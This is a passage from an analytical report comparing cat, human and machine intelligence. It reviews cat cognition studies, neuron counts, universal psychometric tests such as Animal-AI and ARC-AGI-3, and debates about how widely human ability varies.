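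*What's inside your cat's head?*, a review of research on cat cognition (Vitale Shreve and Udell, 2015), reports that cats generally reach stage 5. But they soon forget where an object went. When experimenters held cats back before letting them search, the cats' success fell steeply over the first 10 seconds and was only slightly above chance after a minute. Cats seem to remember for longer where they have eaten. *Time* describes a Japanese experiment in which 49 cats could recall, after 15 minutes, which containers they had eaten from.

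Stage 6 requires the harder version of the hidden-food task, which great apes pass and lemurs fail. Cats failed it in most experiments, including several by the psychologist F. Y. Doré and colleagues. In 1992, Dumas tried a version that was more like hunting. A cat saw food through a transparent part of a screen and set off towards it. While an opaque part blocked the cat's view, the experimenter used a transparent string to pull the food behind another screen. The 19 cats searched in the right place an average of 8.57 times out of 10.

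Dumas's result suggests that tests using the usual containers and screens may underrate cats. But Forman and colleagues mention the objection that the cats could have learnt to associate a place with food without working out how the food got there.

Forman and colleagues tested 18 pet cats at home. In the easy part, the owner or a researcher hid a toy in one of two boxes while the cat watched, then waited a minute. Over 36 trials, the cats found the toy 16 times, searched without finding it 5 times and made no attempt 15 times. When they searched, they looked in the correct box first in 15 of 21 trials. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. This is some evidence that the cats remembered where the toy was, but it is much less impressive than earlier results on the same kind of task.

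The harder part tested for signs of surprise instead of having the cats search. The person hid the toy, blocked the cat's view with a folder and either swapped the boxes or pretended to. The toy then came out of a box, either where the cat had last seen it or in the other position. Infants and dogs usually show more interest when an object turns up in the wrong place, but the cats were more likely to play with the toy when it appeared where they had last seen it.

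Forman and colleagues think this shows that the cats could tell the two events apart. It is hard to conclude much more, because a cat that realised someone might have swapped the boxes behind the folder would have had no reason to be surprised.

### Strings, rattles and odd ones out

In 2009, Whitt and colleagues tested whether 15 cats understood that pulling a string moves the food tied to it. All the cats learnt to pull a single string for a treat. They then chose between two strings, only one of which had food attached. When the strings were parallel, no cat consistently chose the right one. When the strings crossed, one cat consistently chose the wrong one, and the others did no better than chance.

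These failures are fairly informative because the cats could handle the strings and did take part. But Vitale Shreve and Udell report that Whitt and colleagues raised the possibility that cats enjoy pulling strings whether or not they get food. A cat that was playing would have no reason to choose carefully.

Cats did better when the clue was a sound. MRCVSonline describes an experiment with 30 cats in which an experimenter shook a container and then turned it over. Electromagnets controlled whether it rattled and whether anything fell out, so a silent container could drop an object and a rattling one could drop nothing. The cats paid more attention to containers that rattled, apparently because they expected something to fall. Plus Magazine points out that great apes have failed similar tests.

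Saho Takagi, who led the experiment, suspects this ability is related to hunting, according to the science journalist Jason Goldman. That seems plausible, since a cat often hears a mouse before seeing it. The cats could also have learnt from everyday life that rattling things have something inside, without understanding why.

More abstract problems have produced contradictory results. In an *oddity problem*, the animal has to pick the item that differs from the rest. Vet Candy's *Feline Cognition* (2025) describes a 1966 study in which monkeys and chimpanzees learnt to do this and could then solve new examples, while cats and raccoons did no better than chance, even after 4,800 trials. Other early work had suggested that cats could do it, and Vet Candy reports new evidence that they can learn the concept. If so, the 1966 result didn't show that the task was beyond cats, despite the large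 number of trials.

### Words and pictures

Takagi and colleagues (2024) tested whether cats link words to pictures. Live Science's *Cats are better at word association than human babies are, study finds* describes how 31 adult cats watched two nine-second cartoons, each with a recording of their owner repeating a made-up word. "Paramo" went with a red sun and "keraru" with a blue unicorn. The cartoons repeated until the cat's attention fell by half. After a break, the researchers switched some of the words, and the cats looked at the screen longer.

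The cats apparently needed only two nine-second exposures to learn the pairs, while toddlers needed at least four 20-second trials. The headline that cats beat babies is based on this difference, but Carlo Siracusa, a veterinary behaviourist, warned that the comparison is between an adult animal and an immature one of another species. Looking longer shows only that the cats noticed a changed pairing, not that they took "keraru" to be the unicorn's name or would have recognised a different picture of a unicorn when they heard it.

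Cats learn some useful words at home. In *Domestic cats (Felis catus) discriminate their names from other words*, Saito, Shinozuka and colleagues (2019) tested whether cats could tell their own names from ordinary nouns and from the names of cats they lived with. In *Cats learn the names of their friend cats in their daily lives*, household cats heard the name of a cat they lived with and then saw a photo of a cat's face. They looked longer when the face didn't match the name. Cats from a cat café did not, perhaps because they had less chance to learn each name.

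### What a failure can show

Thorndike wrote, "Never will you get a better psychological subject than a hungry cat." Researchers who visit pets at home can't starve them first, and much of their difficulty is getting the cats to take part. Forman and colleagues recruited 25 cats, but two walked away, two were afraid of the researcher, one showed no interest and two weren't there. In a pilot, a large cardboard barrier often frightened the cats away.

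The person running the test matters too. *Cats show an unexpected pattern of response to human ostensive cues* describes giving 38 cats a hiding task designed for dogs and two-year-old children. According to Forman and colleagues, the cats passed when a stranger used cues to get their attention, but not when their owner did.

A failure is weak evidence if cats that could do the task often don't bother. Suppose a tester thinks a cat is equally likely to have some ability or to lack it. Suppose also that a cat with the ability would fail 56% of the time, which was the failure rate in Forman's easy trials, and that a cat without it would always fail. After one failure, the chance that the cat lacks the ability is

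1 / (1 + 0.56) = 0.64

So the failure moves the tester's estimate only from 50% to 64%. Repeating the test ten times would help a lot if the trials were independent, but a cat that is bored during the first trial will probably be bored during the later ones too.

A better solution is to add a trial in which the cat has a reason to act. *Dogs are more like toddlers than cats when it comes to helping* (2026), from Eötvös Loránd University (ELTE) in Hungary, describes a study that did this. Researchers there compared 22 cats with 38 dogs and 19 children aged 16 to 24 months. An experimenter hid a sponge while the child or pet watched, and then the parent or owner searched for it. More than 75% of the dogs and children showed where it was or fetched it. The cats paid attention but rarely helped.

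The researchers then hid food or a favourite toy instead. Scientific American's *Science confirms* reports that cats approached the object and indicated where it was as often as dogs and children did. The cats could clearly keep track of a hidden object, despite their earlier inaction. It is less clear that they understood what their owner was looking for, because a cat that wants food will go to it whether or not anyone else is searching.

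Uncooperative cats can also make the species seem more intelligent than it is. Siracusa points out that researchers have to exclude some cats, which biases the sample. If the bold, attentive cats that remain also learn faster, their scores will be higher than the average cat's.

### Counting neurons

Counting brain cells doesn't require an animal's cooperation. For *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, Jardim-Messeder and colleagues dissolved brain tissue, stained the cell nuclei and counted how many came from neurons. They estimated that a cat's cerebral cortex has about 250 million neurons and a dog's about 528 million. Frederico Azevedo and colleagues had used the same method in 2009 to estimate that the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, or 64 times as many as the cat's.

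The order fits the everyday ranking, but the cat figure comes from one cat and the dog figure from two dogs. Mind Matters (2020) quotes a 2013 article that put cats ahead, with 300 million cortical neurons to dogs' 160 million. Anyone who ranked the two species by neuron count would have had to reverse the order in 2017 because the estimates had changed.

Even an accurate neuron count doesn't measure intelligence. The brown bear in the 2017 study had about 251 million cortical neurons, almost exactly as many as the cat, in a cortex about nine times as heavy. This doesn't show that bears and cats are equally intelligent. Raccoons had 438 million, yet they failed the same oddity problems as cats in 1966. Neurons also have many functions, including movement, sight and hearing, so two species with equal counts may use them very differently.

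Having 64 times as many neurons as cats does not make humans 64 times as intelligent. Neuron counts form a ratio scale, but nobody has shown that intelligence rises in proportion to them. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues predicted that dogs would be more flexible than cats, but they accepted that this would remain largely "a matter of opinion" until someone compared the two directly.

### Cats and infants

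People often describe an animal's intelligence by comparing it with a child's. The psychologist Stanley Coren does this for dogs by adapting *mental age*, the measure behind the first IQ scores. In the January 2025 Live Science article, Coren puts the average dog's mental age at about two and a half years, based on skills such as vocabulary and counting. Coren thinks the comparison helps owners know what to expect. For example, two-year-olds can't fully experience guilt, so a dog that looks guilty is probably just afraid of punishment.

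In the same article, Jennifer Vonk, a psychologist who studies animal cognition, rejects such comparisons for cats: "Other species are not just developmentally delayed humans." Cats evolved to solve different problems in different surroundings, so she would rather ask which abilities make sense for a cat.

Vonk has a good objection to giving a cat a single mental age. Mental age is useful for children because their abilities develop together in a fairly regular order. If a child can find a toy that someone moved out of sight, a parent can guess roughly how well the child talks. A cat's abilities don't fit this order. Cats can find an object they saw being hidden, as babies learn to do at 4 to 10 months, but they usually fail if it is then moved out of sight, a test that children pass by the age of two. They can link a sound with a picture at least as fast as toddlers and hunt better than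 most adult humans, but they never learn to talk.

It still makes sense to compare how often a cat and a child find a hidden toy, if both have a reason to search for it. The Hungarian study made this comparison without giving cats a mental age. But such results are little evidence for or against ranking humans above cats, because that ranking concerns adults, and a cat that beat every toddler at a task could still lose to every adult.

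### Cat against human, task by task

Few of these experiments tested adult humans, because most of the tasks would be too easy for them. The last column of the table is therefore based mostly on common knowledge.

| Task | What cats do | Who does better |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an object hidden in plain view | Usually succeed if they try | Human, at least in reliability |
| Finding an object moved out of sight | Fail most versions | Human |
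| Choosing the string tied to food | No better than chance | Human |
| Telling two dots from three | Succeed after training | Human |
| Learning from a human demonstration | No sign of it with drawers and tubes | Human |
| Using language | Recognise some names and words | Human |
| Telling scents apart | Excel | Cat |
| Catching small prey without tools | Excel | Cat |

In *Cats Did Not Change Their Problem-Solving Behaviours after Human Demonstrations*, cats ignored what a person had shown them and tried to get the food in their own way. Temperament may partly explain this, but it is also a serious limitation, because a person who can learn from others doesn't have to discover every solution alone.

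Dividing hunting into stalking, pouncing and biting would give the cat more wins, but dividing up mathematics, medicine and engineering would give the human far more. The cat's advantage in hunting also depends on the ban on tools. A person who set enough traps in a barn could probably catch more mice in a night than a cat, even without being able to see or hear them. Banning traps makes sense in a test of stalking and pouncing, but banning tools from a test of intelligence excludes one of the main ways people use their intelligence.

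## Giving people, animals and machines the same test

Few researchers have given cats and adult humans the same task, and fewer still have included a machine. Those who try call their project *universal psychometrics*, which *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) defines as the evaluation of cognitive abilities in any kind of subject, whether human, animal or machine.

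### One test or one ability

Testers can compare very different subjects by giving them different tests of the same ability, as psychologists do with children and adults, but they then have to show that the tests measure the same ability. Alternatively, they can give every subject the same task and change only the *interface*, which is how the subject receives information and responds.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, give the example of Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. People assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. She would have scored zero on a test that required spoken answers, but she could have answered the same questions by blinking.

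A fair interface neither adds information about the task nor hides any. Many interfaces can meet this condition, so Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose counting the best result. Leaving out a term for the length of the test, their rule is

U(π, M) = max over θ of Υ(π, M, θ)

where π is the subject, M is the set of tasks, θ is a particular set-up and Υ is the score in that set-up. If a subject scores 0.1 when it has one second to respond and 0.6 when it has ten, its score is 0.6, unless speed is part of the ability in question.

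No tester can try every set-up, so the result will usually be an underestimate. This is Macphail's worry about animals, expressed as a formula. But a long search for the best set-up can produce an overestimate, because the subject gets so much practice that it learns the task.

A test can measure different things in different subjects even when its interface is fair. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program that did fairly well on many IQ tests, although it could do almost nothing else. Hernández-Orallo describes a study that predicted people's intelligence from what they "liked" on social media. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence in people, but it wouldn't show that a bot is intelligent, because anyone can write a bot that likes them.

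### People against a simple learning program

*Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011), a master's thesis supervised by Hernández-Orallo, reports an early attempt to give people and a program exactly the same tasks. The tasks came from the theory behind universal intelligence.

Each task took place on a small network of cells. The subject and two characters, called Good and Evil, moved from cell to cell. At every step, Good left a reward in its cell and Evil left a penalty. Both characters repeated a fixed sequence of moves, so a subject who worked out the sequence could predict where the rewards and penalties would appear. The score was the average reward per step, on a scale from −1 to 1. A subject moving at random would average about 0.

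A full test had seven tasks, each with three to nine cells and 20 to 80 moves. Twenty people took one test each. They were doctoral students, researchers and professors from a university department, so they probably had above-average ability. The program took all 20 tests using *Q-learning*, a standard method that keeps an estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation.

Only the interface differed. The program received the contents of the cells as strings of zeros and ones, while people saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, since a symbol such as a skull for Evil would have given them a hint.

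The people averaged 0.237 and the program averaged 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 20 people, that doesn't show the two were equal. The thesis's statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a lead of about 0.09 for the program to a lead of about 0.05 for the people, so a large human advantage on this test seems unlikely.

Some of the conditions favoured the program. Insa Cabrera had tried 400 combinations of settings for it, in 1,000 sessions each, and kept the best. The people had no practice, and most said they didn't understand how the tasks worked until halfway through the test. They also found the cells' colours distracting. A better interface might have raised their scores, and under the best-result rule those higher scores would count instead.

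An even simpler program also did well in a separate experiment without people. It moved to Good's cell whenever it could reach it, and otherwise moved at random while avoiding Evil. In one task with eight cells, it averaged nearly 0.5 over 10,000 moves. Q-learning overtook it only slowly, ending at about 0.625. The simple program didn't learn, but its designer had programmed it to follow Good, while people had to find out which character to follow.

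Insa Cabrera assumed that humans are more intelligent than Q-learning, and so concluded that the test had failed. This is a reasonable way to check a new instrument. If a thermometer gave the same reading for ice and boiling water, people would blame the thermometer. But if researchers would reject any test that didn't rank humans first, then a test that does so is not independent evidence that humans belong there. Once a test had given sensible results for the clear cases, it could still be useful for those where nobody is sure of the answer.

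According to the thesis, the choice of tasks was to blame. Simple random patterns were most likely to come up, nothing a subject learnt about one pattern helped with the next, and Good and Evil never reacted to anything. People are unusually good at reusing what they know and at dealing with others, so the test left out much of what they do best. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later argued that the prototype could still count as a universal test, because its tasks suited any kind of subject, but that it didn't measure intelligence properly.

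This diagnosis is plausible, but researchers who keep adding tasks that people are good at will eventually have a test that people win. They need a reason for including those tasks other than the result.

### Animal experiments in a simulated arena

Animal-AI avoids some of this problem by borrowing its tasks from experiments that psychologists designed for animals. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced it in response to programs that outperform humans on specific problems but can't generalise.

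The player controls a ball in a square arena 40 times as wide as the ball. The arena can contain walls, ramps, tunnels and blocks that the player can push. Green and yellow balls stand for food, while touching a red ball or a red patch of floor ends the attempt. The player loses points over time, which gives it a reason to hurry, as hunger does for a laboratory animal. The full set has 300 tasks, each in three versions, including mazes, trap tubes, hidden food and escape boxes like Thorndike's.

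In a 2019 competition, developers received the arena and the objects but not the tasks. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) compares 30 of the entries with 52 children aged 6 to 10 on 40 of the tasks. The children earned an average of 61% of the available points, and the programs earned 34%.

The children and the programs did about equally well at fetching visible food and choosing between rewards. The children did better on the other eight levels, which included detours and hidden objects, though neither group did well at using tools. Each of the 40 tasks was solved by at least six children. The two best programs scored higher than only about a fifth of the children.

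Small changes to a task could make a program fail. The competition's winning program could get round a Y-shaped fence when the food was inside the Y, but not when the program started inside and the food was at the point. An animal that understood fences would presumably manage both.

The children had twice as long for each task as the programs and watched a video that explained the rules, while the programs received their exact speed as numbers. The children's scores were related to how often they played certain video games but not clearly to their age, so the test partly measured skill with a keyboard.

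The researchers also left out any player that failed at least half of the four easiest tasks. This removed 7 of the 59 children who had finished and 24 of the 54 programs with complete results. Including them would probably have widened the children's lead, because the rule excluded a much larger share of the programs.

### A program with fixed rules

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the program closest to an autopilot in this research. The program followed rules its designers had written by hand. It sent out 45 virtual rays to detect objects, headed for any food they hit, and turned left or right at random when it got stuck.

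They compared it with two programs that learn from rewards, Dreamer-v3 and PPO, and with one that moved at random. The table shows where each would have finished among 64 programs in the 2019 competition.

| Program | How it chooses its moves | Place out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer-v3 | Learns a model of the arena from experience | 25th |
| Hand-written rules | Heads for food and turns when stuck | 27th |
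| Random | Ignores what it sees | 60th |
| PPO | Learns which actions lead to reward | 61st |

The learning programs did no better than this despite a large advantage. Voudouris and colleagues had trained them for 25 million steps on one version of every task, whereas the competition's entrants had never seen the tasks. Training them for longer, or on tasks in a better order, might have helped.

The hand-written program did well mainly where heading straight for food was enough. In another experiment, the player had to press a button to release food. Dreamer-v3 learnt to press the button, but the hand-written program could only find it, because its rays couldn't detect which side to press.

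These results suggest that a system that learns doesn't always rank above one that doesn't learn. A good fixed rule can beat a poor learner across a fairly wide range of tasks, especially if the tasks share a simple goal that the designer knew in advance.

### Language models in the arena

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave the same 40 tasks to three language models that could also process images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received a picture of the arena, replied with commands such as turning 45 degrees or moving forward ten units, and then received another picture. The models could complete such tasks without special training, but the children did better.

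The interface may have lowered the models' scores, because they saw nothing while the ball was moving and couldn't correct a move that sent it too far. Mecattaf and colleagues chose this setup partly because asking a model for a decision at every frame would have cost too much. The three models are also two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 could do.

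### From under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

Current models have done far better on a different interactive test. ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, again treating intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes simple, unfamiliar games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players can press a few keys or select a cell, but nobody tells them the rules or the goal. The games wait for each move, so quick reactions don't help, and they avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols.

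Each game has several levels. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is roughly

(h / a)²

A model scores 25% if it takes twice as many actions as the person, and 1% if it takes ten times as many. It can earn slightly more than full marks on one level, but its total can't exceed 100%. Later levels count more than early ones.

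At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, which means that the models left most levels unfinished. Slowness alone can't explain a score that low, because ARC Prize stops a model when it has used five times the human number of actions, so any level it finishes is worth at least (1/5)², or 4%.

ARC Prize also reported that humans could solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The 100% therefore describes people as a group, and a typical person might not solve every game. A typical person also wouldn't score 100% by the formula, because h is about the median for people who finished the level, and those who didn't finish would score zero on it. So "100%" and "under 1%" are different measures, though the real gap was still very large.

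The gap closed within eight months, when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the result, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). On the standard set-up, the same model scored 70.3%. If it had finished every level with equal efficiency, that score would have meant using about 19% more actions than the human baseline.

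### What the 30-point gap means

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on an adapted one. This difference comes from the test conditions and is large enough to affect rankings. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, which is above Astra's standard score but below its adapted score. Comparing 79% with 100% would be unfair, since Claude might also do better in a set-up adapted to it.

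The standard set-up gives every model the same short instructions and no extra tools. The model's whole reply carries over to the next turn. Developers can add to this set-up by building a *harness*, software around a model that manages its memory, tools or plans.

An earlier experiment shows why ARC Prize keeps harnesses out of its official scores. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on yet another game the score was 0% with or without it. The model could play the first of these games once it had help, but the results suggest that the harness suited some games and not others.

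*ARC-AGI-3* argues that testing a model with a harness made for these games partly measures the intelligence of the people who built the harness. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's rule supports this only if the harness adds information about the task. A harness that lets a model keep its own notes is more like Allatt's blinking, because people also keep track of their thoughts between moves and nobody counts that as outside help. But if the harness contains advice about how to explore unfamiliar grid games, its designers have done part of the task for the model.

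Which of these better describes the set-up for GPT-6.2 Astra depends on what the adaptation contained. If the adaptation covered only memory and reply format, 100% is the better estimate of the model's ability. The 70.3% score is better for comparing it with other models in the same conditions. Either score would have been far beyond any model in March.

### Is AI still dumber than a cat?

In October 2024, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told *The Wall Street Journal* that AI was dumber than a cat. He argued that cats have a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory, some ability to reason and an ability to plan, and that the language models of the time lacked all four. He thought the models' skill with words led people to overrate them.

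The remark is out of date on reasoning and planning. A model that matches the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 has to explore an unfamiliar game, work out its rules and goal, and plan a series of moves. No research on cats suggests they could do this, even with a suitable interface. The games involve no language, so the result doesn't depend on skill with language.

ARC-AGI-3 includes simple versions of gravity and bouncing, but its designers used a flat grid and separate turns to test reasoning rather than perception. Success on it doesn't show that a model could judge a jump onto a narrow shelf or follow a mouse behind a cupboard. The benchmark also doesn't test memory over days or weeks.

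Animal-AI is closer to what LeCun had in mind, but its results don't show how language models compare with cats. The language models of 2024 scored lower than children aged 6 to 10 on the 40 tasks, but the children would probably beat a cat at most of those tasks too, so a model could still do better than a cat. Nobody seems to have published results for cats on the same tasks.

### How a cat could take these tests

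*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* suggests that animals could eventually take the Animal-AI tests using a joystick, a touchscreen or virtual reality, or in a physical copy of the arena. Researchers have already tested some animals in virtual worlds. Voudouris and colleagues mention one in which chimpanzees found hidden fruit and another used to study memory in capuchin monkeys.

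For a cat, a real arena seems best, since the cat wouldn't need to learn to use a controller. Size would be a problem, because a cat is about half a metre long without its tail, so an arena 40 times its length would be 20 metres across. The experimenters would also have to mask the smell of hidden food, because the simulated ball can't smell and the cat would otherwise have extra information about the task. Walls would need to be too high for the cat to jump, since the ball can't jump.

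For a cat, a row of feeders could replace the cells in the 2011 experiment, with lights to show where Good and Evil are. The cat would get food for choosing Good's feeder. It would have to make 350 choices, so the portions would need to be tiny and the test would take several sessions.

ARC-AGI-3 would be much harder to adapt. The cat would need a touchscreen with large targets and some food after each level. It would first have to learn that touching the screen has an effect, whereas the people who took the test already knew how screens work. The cat might also leave before finishing, while the people received at least $115 for a session and $5 for each game they solved.

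### How an autopilot could take them

An autopilot has no camera and doesn't look for food. To enter Animal-AI, it would need an interface that finds the food, a green ball, in the picture and reports its direction as a heading. The autopilot could then steer to that heading as it does in the air. Allowing for the different controls, it would probably reach the food in an open arena but run into a wall if one were in the way.

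This interface breaks the rule against adding information because it picks out the green ball as the goal, which is part of what the test is supposed to measure. Without that help, though, the autopilot has no error to correct and can't really take the test. The hand-written program in Animal-AI is an easier case because its designers included the rules for finding food in the program itself. A tester could likewise test the autopilot and its interface as one system, but the score would then apply to the combination.

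A tester could also give a cat the autopilot's task. During the Second World War, the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to peck at the image of a target so that their pecks could steer a bomb, although the military never used them in combat. A cat might similarly learn to keep a simulated aircraft level by pawing at a line on a screen, if it were given food for keeping the error small. An autopilot does this well from the start, while a cat would probably still do it badly after many sessions, but only the cat would have learnt the task.

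## Measuring how much people differ

In the Animal-AI arena, the two best programs from the 2019 competition lost to most of the children but beat about a fifth of them. Whether a machine ranks above humans can therefore depend on which humans it is compared with. This would hardly matter if people differed very little in intelligence, as some believe.

Some use this claim against the ranking, as a reason to doubt that intelligence comes in degrees. Others use it to support the ranking, arguing that the differences between people are tiny compared with those between species.

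The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the best-known picture of these steps in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He wrote that in everyday life, the scale of intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein. His diagram puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left of a line that continues far to the right. He argued that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ only by "engine tweaks", and that a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and thought Einstein should be "way off on the right".

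The disagreement is hard to settle because the line has no units. Yudkowsky described distance along it as the difference between brain designs, but the parts he listed (prefrontal cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum) don't separate people from chimpanzees or cats, which also have them. Distance between designs also doesn't rank them. A cat's brain is much more like a human's than either is like an autopilot, but this doesn't show which of the three is the most intelligent.

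### Whether an order of kinds needs variation within them

The objection fails even if people are all much alike, because a tester could still rank humans above cats if every human had the same ability and every cat had the same lower ability. In the same way, all oxygen-16 atoms have the same mass, and all are heavier than helium-4 atoms.

Variation within a kind actually makes the order less clear. Suppose humans score 10 points higher than cats on average, and both sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of s. The chance that a random human beats a random cat is

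Φ(10 / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If s is 2, the human wins 99.98% of the time. If s is 10, the human wins only 76% of the time.

Human intelligence varies enough to overlap with that of cats. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI progress, notes that some people in comas would fail almost any task and suggests that others are probably spread all the way from there to world champions. An ordinary cat can solve more problems than a person in a coma, so the everyday ranking must be about typical healthy adults.

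The objection is right that psychologists couldn't find a general factor if people didn't vary, because they calculate it from differences in test scores. They would lose one source of evidence that intelligence comes in degrees, but they could still compare adults with children, or one species with another.

### Wechsler's ratios

The psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed some of the most widely used IQ tests, tried to measure how much people differ in a 1935 book, *The Range of Human Capacities*. He collected about ninety sets of measurements, on groups of between 200 and nearly 100,000 people. According to Stephenson's review of the book (1936), Wechsler took the 2nd and the 999th person in every 1,000 and divided the higher figure by the lower.

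| Measurement | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning task | 3.81 |

The ratios are surprisingly small, though they tend to be larger for more complex abilities. Wechsler concluded that people differ less than most of us believe. He also seems to have favored neat numbers. He had once suggested that the greatest possible ratio was 2.718, the base of natural logarithms, and in the book the ratios appeared to cluster around powers of 1.26. Stephenson doubted both patterns.

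Wechsler left out the 1st and the 1,000th person because extreme results are often unreliable, and Stephenson thought this was reasonable. In a world of about eight billion people, the same rule excludes about eight million at each end, and Einstein would surely be among them. The ratios therefore can't show where Einstein belongs on Yudkowsky's line.

Stephenson also gave a counterexample from an intelligence test that about 400 students a year took for entrance to University College London. The 2nd and 999th in 1,000 scored 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. University applicants probably vary less than the whole population, so the ratio for the whole population is probably larger. Each question had a time limit, and the slowest students rarely finished a question in time. Stephenson thought a longer test would widen the gap, and that everything depended on "what one takes to be 'units of amount.'"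 He accepted Wechsler's ratios for physical measurements but expected much larger ones for mental abilities.

Even the word "capacity" can mislead. Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity* notes that Wechsler used it to mean what a person can do now. A car boot's capacity, by contrast, is how much luggage it could hold. Wechsler's ratios include the effects of schooling and practice, so they don't measure how much people differ in potential.

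### Dividing one IQ by another

In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's diagram, someone argued for a narrow human range of intelligence by dividing an IQ of 160 by the average of 100. By this calculation, a person four standard deviations above average is only 1.6 times as able as the average person. Another participant replied that nobody knows how much ability 15 IQ points represent.

The reply is correct because IQ has no true zero, and the 1.6 comes entirely from the testers' choice of an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If they had chosen a standard deviation of 24, the same person would have an IQ of 196 and seem 1.96 times as able. With an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 15, the person would score 1,060 and seem only 1.06 times as able.

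Using the number of correct answers instead of IQ doesn't help. Suppose the average person gets 30 questions right out of 60, the standard deviation is 6, and the person with an IQ of 160 gets 54 right. The ratio is 1.8. Adding or removing questions that everyone gets right changes this ratio but not the IQs. If the tester removes 20 such questions, the scores become 10 and 34, and the ratio is 3.4. If the tester instead adds 100, the scores become 130 and 154, and the ratio is 1.18.

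Wechsler's ratio for IQ has a similar problem. On the modern scale, the 2nd and 999th people in 1,000 would score about 56 and 144 on any test, because testers fit the scores to a bell curve. That is a ratio of 2.6, but it would be nearly 6 if the scale used a standard deviation of 24 instead of 15.

A ratio of 1.04 between two body temperatures in degrees Celsius would be less than 1.005 in kelvins, because kelvins start from absolute zero.

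Chess gives a more dramatic example. Players have Elo ratings, which they gain or lose according to their results. A champion rated 2,800 has twice the rating of a club player rated 1,400. But only differences between Elo ratings have a meaning, and under the usual formula a player who is d points ahead should score

10^(d/400)

points for each point the opponent scores. For a lead of 1,400, that is about 3,160 points. The same gap in ability can therefore look like a factor of two or a factor of three thousand.

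Whether the human range is narrow depends on the unit and on what the range is compared with. Wechsler's ratios compare people only with one another. To test Yudkowsky's diagram, a researcher would also need to measure chimpanzees and mice in the same unit.

### Similar brains, different abilities

AI Impacts accepts that human brains are nearly identical to one another when compared with those of other animals, but disputes that people must therefore have similar abilities. Runners also have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest run 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre runners, and a mile about four times as fast.

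It attributes this to *mutational load*, the harmful mutations that people carry. New ones appear in each generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people always carry some. If many of these slightly impair the brain, people will differ in ability even though they share the same basic design, just as a machine with one broken part can work much worse than others of the same design.

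This seems enough to defeat the argument from similar brains. It also weakens conclusions drawn from a wide range of human intelligence, as AI Impacts admits. Random changes to a machine can easily break it but rarely improve it. Large differences between people therefore don't show how hard it would be to build something more intelligent than a person.

### How much workers produce

Output at work has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one worker produces twice as much as another. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, combined studies that measured how much different employees produced. They adjusted for measurement error and for employers not hiring everyone who applies.

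*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) explains what the results mean for a worker at the 84th percentile, one standard deviation above average. The last column of the table compares that worker with one at the 16th percentile, assuming a bell curve.

| Type of job | Standard deviation, as a share of average output | 84th percentile compared with 16th |
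|---|---|---|
| Unskilled and semi-skilled | 19% | 1.5 times |
| Skilled | 32% | 1.9 times |
| Managerial and professional | 48% | 2.8 times |

The differences were even larger in sales. As with Wechsler's ratios, people differ more when the task is more complex.

A bell curve can't describe the output of the most extreme workers. In professional jobs, it would give the 2nd worst person in 1,000 a negative output, about −40% of the average. Some jobs also have a few people who produce far more than a bell curve would predict. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study of scientific laboratories in which the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the bottom ones. *How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd, 2021) reports that the top 1% of bestselling authors stay on bestseller lists more than 25 times as long as the median one.

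But success can exaggerate differences in ability. If most readers buy the slightly better of two thrillers, its author may sell ten times as many copies without being ten times as good a writer. Luck and publicity also affect success. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours concludes in its review *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) that the differences can be very important but are often overstated.

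Wechsler thought geniuses had only slightly more capacity than other very able people, and that this small advantage produced their vast output. If so, people could differ little in capacity even though they differ widely in achievement. This report's working definition of intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, so achievement is hard to ignore, but no single kind of achievement covers a wide range of goals.

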